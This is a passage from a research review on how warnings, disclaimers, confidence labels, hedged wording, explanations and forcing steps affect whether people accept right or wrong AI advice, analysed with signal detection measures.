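On the close images where the AI was right, people made errors at nearly the same rate with a warning as without one. This doesn't show that they were equally willing to follow the AI's advice. Participants gave no answer before seeing the advice, so the experiments measured only final errors, and a person who rejects correct advice on an easy image usually gives the right answer anyway. A warning could therefore have made people ignore the AI completely while barely changing these error rates.

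In the third experiment, people had little to lose by ignoring the AI. People without it would have made about two errors on 60 images, while people with it made about four, whether or not they had read the warning. If everyone had answered before seeing the AI's advice, they would have disagreed with it on about 11 images, and the AI would have been right on only one or two of those. Almost any increase in caution would look good under these conditions, because by the break-even rule a warning would improve decisions even if it reduced acceptance of right advice (H) by six times as much as acceptance of wrong advice (F).

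The exception was the close images that the AI got right. People without the AI made errors on 13% of these, so its advice could help. People with the AI made errors on 3% without the warning and 5% with it. The warning may have slightly reduced the benefit, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

Vicente and Matute acknowledge that the task was easy, but say that organizations also use AI for work people can do well alone, to save time and labour or to offset tiredness. The experiments are therefore a fair model of some jobs, such as sorting large numbers of simple cases, but they can't show what a warning does when people need the AI's help. Vicente and Matute caution that warnings may cause excessive distrust of systems that outperform people.

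### A disclaimer, highlighted words and an unstated answer

Harder questions can reveal both when people follow bad advice and when they reject good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 people to answer two reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in jars shown in two photographs. Participants answered alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. They could earn a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers chose good and bad advice equally often. Before seeing the advice, people got only 36% of the five-option reasoning questions right, so they could miss many correct answers by rejecting good advice.

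Participants saw the advice in one of four forms. The plain version gave an answer and an explanation. The second added a disclaimer that reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem, because the AI might not know their full context. The third highlighted uncertain words, using red or pink for those the language model had assigned the lowest probability when generating the text. The fourth left the answer implicit. On the reasoning questions it gave reasons for an option without naming it, and on the jars it left out the last step of the calculation.

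On the reasoning questions, the results were as follows.

| Form of advice | Acceptance of right advice (H) | Acceptance of wrong advice (F) | H ÷ F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Bo and colleagues judge appropriate reliance by the ratio in the last column, and only the disclaimer improved it significantly. The ratio is flawed because it can rise when people merely become more cautious. For example, the hypothetical warning used earlier to illustrate the break-even rule would raise it from 1.7 to 1.9 while hardly changing discrimination.

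The signal detection measures show separate effects on discrimination (d′), which is how well participants told good advice from bad, and on caution. On the reasoning questions, discrimination was 0.26 with plain advice and 0.70 with the disclaimer, which hardly changed caution. Highlighting raised discrimination only to 0.36 but made participants clearly more cautious, so they rejected more of the good advice as well as more of the bad. Leaving the answer implicit increased both discrimination and caution somewhat.

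At these rates, highlighting would help on balance only if the AI were wrong in more than about 44% of disagreements. The true threshold would be higher, because a person who rejects the AI's wrong answer to a five-option question may well keep a different wrong answer.

When estimating the jars, participants could move part of the way towards the advice, so Bo and colleagues used the weight of advice to count reliance at three levels. An estimate counted as reliant at the first level if it moved towards the advice at all, at the second if it moved more than halfway, and at the third if it moved nearly the whole way. Good advice here means a number that would have improved the participant's estimate. Each cell gives H, then F.

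| Form of advice | Moved at all | Moved more than halfway | Moved nearly all the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91%, 85% | 80%, 61% | 47%, 32% |
| With a disclaimer | 91%, 78% | 74%, 53% | 39%, 21% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 93%, 77% | 80%, 58% | 30%, 23% |
| With the answer left implicit | 67%, 57% | 45%, 45% | 34%, 33% |

No version significantly improved appropriate reliance on this task. At the middle level, the disclaimer lowered both rates by similar amounts and barely changed discrimination (0.57, against 0.56 for plain advice). Leaving the answer implicit worked worst. At the same level, people who had to finish the calculation themselves accepted good advice no more often than bad. The article reports that the fall in H from 80% to 45% was not significant (p = 0.17), but that p-value looks like a misprint for a drop of that size. Many participants may have decided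 that the last step was not worth the effort.

The disclaimer may have worked better on the reasoning questions because its advice to verify was easier to follow there. People could check the AI's argument against the passage, but they couldn't check its bean count because some beans were hidden behind others. Bo and colleagues suggest instead that the disclaimer added just enough effort to interrupt a habit without making the AI's advice tiresome to use. Their experiment doesn't test either explanation.

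The disclaimer's success may also be due to chance. Bo and colleagues compared each of three designs with plain advice on the H ÷ F ratio four times, once on the reasoning questions and three times on the jars. One significant result in twelve comparisons (p = 0.04) would not be surprising even if none of the designs helped. The finding also rests on only two reasoning questions. The rise in H from 66% to 71% was well within chance, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. There is reasonable evidence that the disclaimer reduced over-reliance without obvious harm on these questions, but only weak evidence that it made people better judges of advice.

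The disclaimer had a useful effect on confidence. On the reasoning questions, across all four versions, people gained more confidence when they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they made the right one. With the disclaimer, those who followed the advice gained less confidence if it was wrong than if it was right. The disclaimer also took people hardly any extra time. On the jars, highlighting made people rate the AI as less accurate and less helpful, and leaving the answer implicit nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to the original question, but more effort did not lead to better decisions.

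### Warnings about persuasion

A warning can also draw attention to an AI's purpose. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with a language model instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read that language models can make honest mistakes, but can also be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may then present only one side of an issue.

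The warning cut the change in people's views by about half (48%, with a likely range of 37% to 59%). That was a small effect, about two points on a scale from 0 to 100, because the conversations did not change people's views much even without the warning. People's trust in generative AI in general fell by less than a point, which was not statistically significant.

Orchinik and Rand suggest that the warning was at least partly targeted, since people resisted the persuasion without turning against AI as a whole. But trust ratings poorly predict which advice people accept, and the experiments had no right or wrong answers. In nearly every conversation the model argued against what the participant already believed, so a warned person who dismissed a sound argument counted as protected. The same warning might make AI less effective at talking people out of false beliefs, a question Orchinik and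 Rand leave for later work.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would take. This more specific warning worked no better than the general one. Participants were still not told which of the AI's claims were weak, so they had no better way to separate good arguments from bad.

### Effects on accurate content

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found that labelling posts as AI-generated did not make readers doubt every post that carried the label. They showed 433 people in China eight short social media posts about food safety and disease prevention, all written by GPT-4. Four were accurate and the other four were based on known rumours. Each post appeared at random with or without a red label stating that it "was detected as being generated by AI", and participants rated its credibility from 1 to 5.

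The label lowered the credibility ratings of accurate posts by about 0.2 points and raised those of false posts by about 0.7. Without labels, people rated the accurate posts about 0.8 points higher than the false ones. With labels, that gap disappeared, and people could no longer tell the two apart.

Lin and Zhang suggest that the label made false claims seem objective because people associate machines with facts, and made good explanations seem less expert because people also associate machines with a lack of human understanding. They didn't test this idea. The label lowered ratings of accurate posts more among people with a more negative view of AI. On food safety, it made false posts more credible even to these people, though by less than it did for others.

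The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It comes from only eight posts on two topics, read in spring 2024, and earlier studies mostly found that such labels lowered the credibility of all labelled content. Participants also rated the posts rather than using them to make decisions. But the labels aren't meant to produce either pattern. All eight posts came from an AI, so the label was accurate on every one but gave no information about which were true, and readers who took it as a sign of good or bad quality were bound to misuse it.

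False warnings can do harm even when people have evidence that the warnings are false. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which participants saw bar charts of the returns from two investment models and chose between them. One model paid men and women the same, while the other paid more on average but favoured one gender. Without a warning, people chose the fair model 38% of the time. This rose to 54% when the researchers put a note above the biased model stating that it was unfair to a specific gender. It fell to 25% when they put the same note above the fair model, although the chart showed equal returns for men and women.

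The accurate warning moved people towards the fair model, and the false one moved them away by a similar amount. Participants seem to have given the warning more weight than the numbers beside it. They chose between systems, not between a person's answer and an AI's, so the study gives no values for H or F. But it suggests that people may accept a warning as uncritically as they accept advice.

Research on news offers an analogy for general warnings. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Some participants saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage about the spread of misinformation, while a control group saw none of these. All participants then rated the accuracy of true and false claims on a four-point scale.

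In the United States, one version of the news coverage lowered belief in false claims by 0.14 points and in true claims by 0.13, as a rise in general caution would. Fact-checks, which deal with particular claims, lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 to 0.37 points, and one of the two kinds also lowered belief in true claims by 0.11. Fact-checks were the only messages that clearly improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, and they did so only in the United States. In Poland, the same version of the news coverage made people worse at telling them apart. In Hong Kong, none of the messages had a significant effect.

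The researchers conclude, in line with the break-even rule, that because most news people see is true, a small loss of belief in true claims may outweigh a larger loss of belief in false ones. For AI advice, the same reasoning applies only when the person and the AI disagree. News readers also usually have no answer of their own to fall back on. The news research shows that general warnings can reduce belief in accurate information, but not how large the reduction would be for someone with their own opinion about a scan.

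### Why constant warnings fade

Bo and colleagues doubt that their disclaimer would keep working in a product people use every day. They cite research on alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that keep proving unfounded. They expect a fixed disclaimer to be most useful to new or occasional users, such as students who consult a tutoring chatbot now and then.

People can stop responding to a repeated warning because they no longer notice it, or because they notice it but have learned that it predicts nothing. Suppose a chatbot is wrong in one answer out of 20 and shows the same disclaimer under each. A user who checks every answer will find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20, and after a few weeks will have good evidence that the disclaimer is no guide to when checking is worthwhile. Parasuraman and Riley described the same problem with alarms for rare dangers. Making the disclaimer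 larger or brighter may help users notice it, but it won't help them tell which answers to check.

A warning that appears only once may also wear off because people forget it. Vicente and Matute showed their warning once, before a session of about 15 minutes. In the American part of the misinformation experiments, the effects of the two posts had disappeared when the researchers questioned participants again a week later. A warning that appears constantly may instead wear off because people get used to it. None of these experiments followed people through weeks of using an AI, so it is unknown how quickly disclaimers lose their effect with regular use.

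People may also learn little from a general warning, because many already know that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and users were about as aware of this as non-users. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, three-quarters said they checked its output at least some of the time. A warning can still remind people of what they already believe about AI's mistakes.

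Respondents also marked phrases in sample messages as helpful or unhelpful. About four people found an instruction to verify the results helpful for every one who found it unhelpful. For the phrase "AI can make mistakes", the ratio was only about 1.5 to 1. Kelley and colleagues recommend that companies give clear advice on checking instead of vague, repeated warnings. They work for Google and the Ad Council, an American non-profit that runs public information campaigns.

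The survey measured what people liked, but a warning that annoys people could still prevent errors. It also relied on people's accounts of their own behavior. Some said they checked only when an answer looked suspicious, which would miss the convincing mistakes that mislead people most. One respondent said they checked at first and then became "more trusting" with experience.

Bo and colleagues suggest two ways to keep disclaimers effective for longer. A chatbot could vary its disclaimers and work them into the conversation, so that users can't predict them, or it could show them only when errors are especially likely. Varying the wording may hold users' attention for longer, but they would still learn that the disclaimers don't indicate when an error is likely. Showing disclaimers selectively would give users a reason to keep reading them.

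### What a better warning would contain

A useful warning describes when the system fails. Vicente and Matute's AI could have come with a message such as "This system often makes mistakes when the two colours are nearly equal. Judge those samples yourself." The message would have covered 20 of the 60 images. The AI was wrong on half of those 20 and right on all the other 40.

The third experiment suggests how much a more specific warning could help. People who had read the general warning made about 3.8 errors in 60 images. They would have made about 1.7 if they had judged the 20 close images as well as people did without the AI, and followed its advice on the rest. A warning that named the exact type of image the AI misread could have reduced this to about 0.4, because people could then have followed the AI's good advice on the other close images too. Nobody tested such a warning, and these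 calculations assume that people would follow it perfectly. But they show how a warning can reduce over-reliance without increasing under-reliance, by making people cautious only where the AI is likely to be wrong.

In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, one respondent wanted to know which "categories are more reliable", and others asked how often AI is wrong and how to check it quickly. An overall error rate would answer only some of these questions, because people couldn't tell from it which answers to doubt.

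Specific detail about an AI helps people only if it lets them tell its good advice from its bad advice. Orchinik and Rand's participants learned which way the AI would argue, and it made no measurable difference. A hospital could likewise give radiologists accurate facts about how it trained and tested a system without helping them read scans. If the software misses more tumours in dense breast tissue than elsewhere, it would be more useful to tell them that and advise them not to rely on its all-clear for those scans. Unlike a general warning, this would not also discourage them from accepting its advice when it flags a possible tumour.

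The warning also has to remain accurate as the system changes. Gaba and colleagues' participants turned away from a fair model because of a false label, and a warning becomes false if developers fix the fault it describes without updating the text. If an update solved the software's problem with dense tissue, radiologists who still followed the old warning would reject good advice. Vicente and Matute recommend that warnings match a system's actual accuracy. For a system that changes every few months, that means retesting it and revising the warning each time.

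Even an accurate warning that names specific cases as doubtful may lead people to conclude that all the others are safe, and to accept wrong advice there that they would otherwise have questioned. How much harm this does depends on the share of errors the warning covers. In Vicente and Matute's task, such a warning would have covered all of them. If it covered only half, added over-reliance on the remaining cases could cancel out the gain on the ones it named.

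European law expects people who oversee high-risk systems to understand those systems' limitations, but developers can't describe failures they haven't found. To write a warning like the one for dense tissue, they have to test the system separately on different kinds of cases and find a kind that it handles badly and that users can recognize. This is feasible for software with one narrow job, but much harder for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject and may get one date right and the next one wrong, with no difference that a user could see.

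## Showing which answers to doubt: confidence, wording and explanations

A signal that appears more often on wrong answers can help people decide which advice to reject, unlike a constant disclaimer or a single figure for overall accuracy. If an AI shows low confidence mainly when it is wrong, people can doubt those answers and accept the rest, which lowers acceptance of wrong advice (F) while barely reducing acceptance of right advice (H). Explanations could work the same way if they looked different for wrong answers than for right ones.

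### Calibration and discrimination

An AI's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Of 100 answers marked 80% confident, about 80 should be right, and of 100 marked 60% confident, about 60 should be. If only 70 of the first 100 are right, the AI is overconfident at that level by 10 percentage points. Researchers often summarize these gaps as the expected calibration error, which is their average size, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. If exactly 60 of the second 100 are right, the error for all 200 answers is 5 percentage points.

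Good calibration is not enough for confidence scores, just as it is not enough for trust in Lee and See's account. An AI that is right 77% of the time and gives every answer a score of 77% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help users tell which answers to doubt. An AI that gave all its right answers 99% and all its wrong ones 95% would be badly overconfident, but a user who noticed the pattern could catch every error. The usual measure of how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

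In a hypothetical example, software marks each answer "confident" or "unsure". When people disagree with a "confident" answer, they accept it 50% of the time if it is right (H) and 34% if it is wrong (F). For "unsure" answers, the rates are 20% and 10%. Within each label, people are about as good at telling right advice from wrong as in Berger and colleagues' pooled data, so the label changes only their caution.

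| Labels | Answers marked "confident" | H | F | Discrimination (d′) | Right in 34 disagreements, if the AI is right in 21 | Right in 34, if the AI is right in 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| Informative | 80% of right ones, 30% of wrong ones | 44% | 17% | 0.80 | 20.0 | 23.1 |
| Uninformative | half of each | 35% | 22% | 0.39 | 17.5 | 20.9 |
| Overconfident | all right ones, 90% of wrong ones | 50% | 32% | 0.48 | 19.4 | 20.9 |

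Informative labels raise H and lower F. Uninformative labels make people accept more of some advice and less of other advice, and the changes roughly cancel out. Overconfident labels mainly make people less cautious, which improves decisions with the more accurate AI because people were rejecting too much of its advice. An overconfident system can therefore look successful in a study of accuracy while increasing over-reliance by more than half.

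### How well a language model's confidence tracks its errors

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared three language models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read those answers. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 assigned internally to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked a version of GPT-4o whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants read the model's answer and explanation without seeing these probabilities, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

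The models' internal confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.78 on the trivia. The readers' estimates had an AUC of about 0.6 for all three models, not much better than guessing. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about errors that their written answers didn't convey. The readers' AUC is close to the 62% that follows from Berger and colleagues' pooled data, although the tasks were different.

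Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations, which tend to be convincing. After producing an answer, a model may also produce text that supports it. The experiments tested neither idea.

Those models are now old, but later figures are similar. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies from 2024 and 2025 and reports AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. It notes that earlier research focused on calibration, where models often did well, but that separating right answers from wrong ones remains difficult. In its example, developers who wanted to cut a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also have to withhold more than half of the right ones. If they showed the doubtful answers with a warning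 instead, the warning would appear on more than half of the right answers, and people who heeded it would lose much of that good advice.

The newest models make fewer errors, but a lower error rate doesn't by itself make the remaining errors easier to spot. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (November 2026) treats a range of failures, from invented facts to stereotyped writing, as forms of miscalibration. It describes the problem as especially clear in AI agents, which repeatedly have to decide whether to act, check their results or ask for help.

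### Confidence in numbers

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) displayed confidence scores that separated right from wrong advice well. They ran experiments with 1,626 people, using beer reviews, book reviews and law-school admission questions. The AI judged whether each review was positive. Its raw confidence was poorly calibrated, so the researchers corrected it using other reviews. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, seven of them among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence.

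People who saw the AI's advice and its confidence score did better than either the AI or people alone. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people without it. But every group that got advice also saw the score, so the experiment can't show whether the score itself helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, came closer to separating the two. They gave 108 people 20 questions about meal planning for diabetes. Participants answered each question first on their own, then after seeing only the AI's advice, and finally with one of six aids, including written explanations, visual explanations and the AI's confidence level.

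Given only the AI's advice, participants could barely tell when it was right. When they had a wrong answer and the AI had the right one, they corrected theirs in 200 of 481 cases (42%). When they had the right answer and the AI was wrong, they gave theirs up in 94 of 203 cases (46%). Chen and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but participants failed to take right advice in 281 cases, three times as many as the 94 in which they gave up a right answer. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, while the AI alone was right 78% of the time.

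Accuracy rose significantly in the group that saw the AI's confidence (p = 0.004). The AI was right in most disagreements, so participants could have become more accurate by following it more often, without getting better at choosing which advice to accept. Each aid had only 18 participants, and a significant gain in one small group is weak evidence that its aid was better than the others. The article is inconsistent about which explanations improved performance, naming the written ones in its abstract and the visual ones in its results section.

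### Confidence in words

Chatbots usually express doubt in words, and small differences in wording can matter. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" may partly be chance, though the larger contrast between doubt and certainty is clear.

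In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues tested whether wording could convey the information in the models' probabilities. They had the models write explanations of varying length that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People had less confidence in answers that expressed more doubt. Longer explanations raised their confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of confidence).

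The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates separated right from wrong answers better with these responses than with the models' usual explanations. So wording that follows an informative confidence signal can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, at least when they are judging the AI.

But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Doubting an answer is useful only to someone who can find a better one, and few participants were experts in the subjects. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. The researchers had selected the questions to include many that were hard for the models.

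In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look for answers in any source. Most participants also saw an answer presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. These answers were taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and were right on four questions and wrong on the other four. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so hedged answers were no more or less likely to be right.

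People answered only once, so the results are rates of agreement and not H and F.

| Group | Agreed with the AI's right answers | Agreed with its wrong answers | Discrimination (d′) | Caution (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 0.96 | −0.73 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 1.24 | −0.67 |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 1.15 | −0.20 |

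Hedges placed at random seem to have helped people tell right advice from wrong, with little drop in how often they followed right advice. Overall accuracy was 73% with first-person hedges and 64% without hedges, a significant difference. The gain from impersonal hedges was smaller and not significant. People without the AI were right 74% of the time, so the hedges did little more than undo the harm from an AI that was wrong on half of the questions.

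In the first-person group, by contrast, people agreed with just over 92% of right answers without a hedge and 89% of those with one. For wrong answers, the rates were 56% and 48%. Discrimination was about 1.3 in both cases, so a hedge on a particular answer made people more cautious about it but no better at telling whether it was right, as expected from a random signal.

Occasional hedges may have led people to check all the answers more carefully, which would explain both results. People in the first-person group said they had searched the internet for 27% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group without hedges, but this difference was not significant. The separate results for right and wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis of only four questions of each kind, so the rise in discrimination is uncertain.

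Random hedges would be a poor choice for a more accurate system. If an AI were wrong on 5% of questions and hedges changed people's behaviour as they did within the first-person group, people would make two or three fewer right decisions for every 100 hedged answers. Hedges can avoid this loss only if they appear mostly on wrong answers. Even then, they may discourage people from using the system, since participants who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use it again.

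A second way to express doubt is to mark the uncertain words in an answer. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, this mainly made people more cautious.

### Explanations that persuade

Many researchers hoped that explanations would expose an AI's mistakes, because people should be able to spot bad reasons. Bansal and colleagues tested this by adding explanations to the advice and confidence scores in their experiments. For reviews, the explanations highlighted the words or sentences that supported the AI's rating. For the law-school questions, they were short arguments written by people.

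None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over advice with confidence alone. On beer reviews, people were right 88% of the time when they also saw why the AI had chosen its answer, and 89% when they didn't. On beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Such explanations make people less cautious about the AI's advice in general, but barely change how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

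One exception was book reviews, where explaining the AI's choice made people about 5 points more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these obvious errors taught participants to rely on the AI less.

They also tried explanations that changed with the AI's confidence. The interface always showed the case for the AI's answer, and when confidence was low it added the case for the next most likely answer. People agreed with low-confidence answers less often when they saw both cases than when they saw only one. They were right to be more cautious about these answers, but overall accuracy still didn't improve significantly. To do better, people had to solve the doubtful cases themselves and catch the few errors the AI made with high confidence, and the explanations may not have helped with either.

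Casolin and colleagues later tested three kinds of explanation with 274 participants, who answered before and after seeing the AI's advice. One kind showed which features of a case influenced the AI, another showed similar cases, and the third combined the two. None of them improved reliance over advice alone. Explanations with examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them followed more wrong advice.

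### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations reduced over-reliance in a series of experiments on mazes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) proposed that people decide whether to check advice by weighing the effort against the benefit. An explanation should therefore lead more people to check if it makes checking much easier than solving the task, but not if it is as hard to work through as the task itself.

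Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so participants could find the error by tracing the route.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes but reduced over-reliance on the largest (50 by 50 squares). A second study described the route in words ("left, up, right"), which people had to follow step by step. This did not reduce over-reliance compared with giving no explanation. Higher pay for correct answers ($0.50 a maze instead of $0.01) reduced over-reliance. When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed the wrong suggestions.

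The highlighted route probably helped people tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. It made them more accurate on the largest mazes. Simply rejecting more of the AI's suggestions would have made them less accurate, because the AI was right on four mazes out of five. But the accuracy result comes from an exploratory analysis, and the AI's mistakes were unusually easy to show.

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues from such results that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that whether it accurately describes the AI's reasoning matters little. The paper compares the maze to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Highlighted words in a hotel review don't allow such a check, because seeing that "luxury" influenced the AI doesn't establish whether the review is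 fake.

They listed 29 results from earlier studies and judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answers in five. In all five, human-AI teams did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, the teams did not, and in the remaining three, they did just as well without explanations.

This evidence is not conclusive, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. One of their five successes is Feng and Boyd-Graber's study of quiz questions, but Bansal and colleagues, a team that included Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among the studies in which the AI alone would have done better. A convincing test needs new experiments that vary how easily people can check an answer.

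*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes close to such a test. The researchers gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional language model answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The links were real and mostly led to accurate information, so participants could use them to check the answer. An explanation alone gave them little beyond its own claims.

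| Form of answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discrimination (d′) | Caution (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Without sources, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones, so discrimination was negative. This happened because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. These figures are again rates of agreement.

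Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, mostly by reducing their caution. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones and barely changed their caution. The effect of sources on agreement differed significantly between right and wrong answers, and was mostly a fall in agreement with wrong ones. The verification account predicts this difference between sources and explanations.

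The account also holds only if people use what they are given. In this experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When people opened one, they rejected 37% of wrong answers and accepted the other 63%. When they had links but left them closed, they rejected 24%. People who open links may be more careful to begin with, so the links may explain only part of the difference.

Contradictions within an explanation are another sign of error, and people can spot them from the text alone. One wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, and with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. But the contradictions arose by chance on only three questions, which may have differed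 from the others in other ways. No right answer had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people would reject right advice because its explanation contradicted itself.

A flaw in an AI's explanation or sources doesn't prove that its answer is wrong. For example, a route through a maze is wrong if it passes through a wall, but the exit it leads to may still be the right one. A broken link or a bad argument is a reason to check further, and a person who treats it as proof of a wrong answer may reject correct advice.

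For many tasks, nobody can design an explanation that lets people check the AI's answer in time. Fok and Weld think this is true of most tasks that researchers have studied, such as predicting stock prices or whether a defendant will be arrested again. An informative confidence mark could still help here. A hospital planner who can't check a forecast of tomorrow's admissions could use the mark to decide how far to move their own estimate towards the forecast.

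## Making people check: thinking steps, timed friction and training

Source links help only people who open them, and many never do. Some designers therefore add a forcing step, an interface feature that makes people think before they see or accept the AI's advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses are meant to keep doctors from settling on a diagnosis too soon.

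### Answering first, waiting and asking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested forcing steps with 199 people. For each photographed meal, participants had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a similar-tasting replacement with fewer, from about ten options each. A simulated AI suggested a swap and estimated the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. It was right about which ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates and suggested removing something else.

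The forcing steps were:

- **Answering first.** People chose their own swap, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Waiting.** People saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- **Asking.** The suggestion stayed hidden until people clicked a button to see it.

For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and its explanation at once, and others had no AI. The table gives the share of meals in which people chose the right ingredient to remove. Buçinca and colleagues published the first and last columns. The middle column is an estimate based on those two and on the AI being right for three-quarters of the meals.

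| | AI wrong | AI right (estimated) | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Advice shown at once | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Advice with a forcing step | 27% | 67% | 57% |

Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing steps reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing step removed the ingredient the AI suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice immediately. But people with a forcing step were still far less accurate on these meals than people without the AI, and the steps undid less than half of the harm. The three steps did not differ significantly.

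Alongside this gain, people probably rejected some correct advice. Their accuracy when the AI was right seems to have fallen by about 5 points. Because the published figures are rounded, the loss could be anywhere from 3 to 7 points, and chance makes it even more uncertain. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

People seem to have become better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, as well as more cautious. In a rough signal detection estimate based on how often people agreed with the AI, discrimination (d′) rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 and caution (c) rose from −0.5 to −0.2. On these figures, a forcing step improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases, the same changes in behaviour would lead to nearly four fewer right answers per hundred.

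These are rates of agreement, not H and F, because the comparison group gave no answer before seeing the advice. Any study of this forcing step has the same problem, because the step is asking for a first answer and the comparison group has to skip it. Researchers therefore have to compare the groups by agreement or accuracy.

### Who liked the steps and who gained from them

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design protects people from wrong advice and how much they like it. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than designs that showed the advice at once (2.95 against 2.64 on a scale from 1 to 5). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but those differences could be due to chance. Most of the evidence for the trade-off is that people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when its advice was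 wrong. This is a correlation, and trusting people may follow more advice whatever the design, so it doesn't establish that protection has to be unpleasant.

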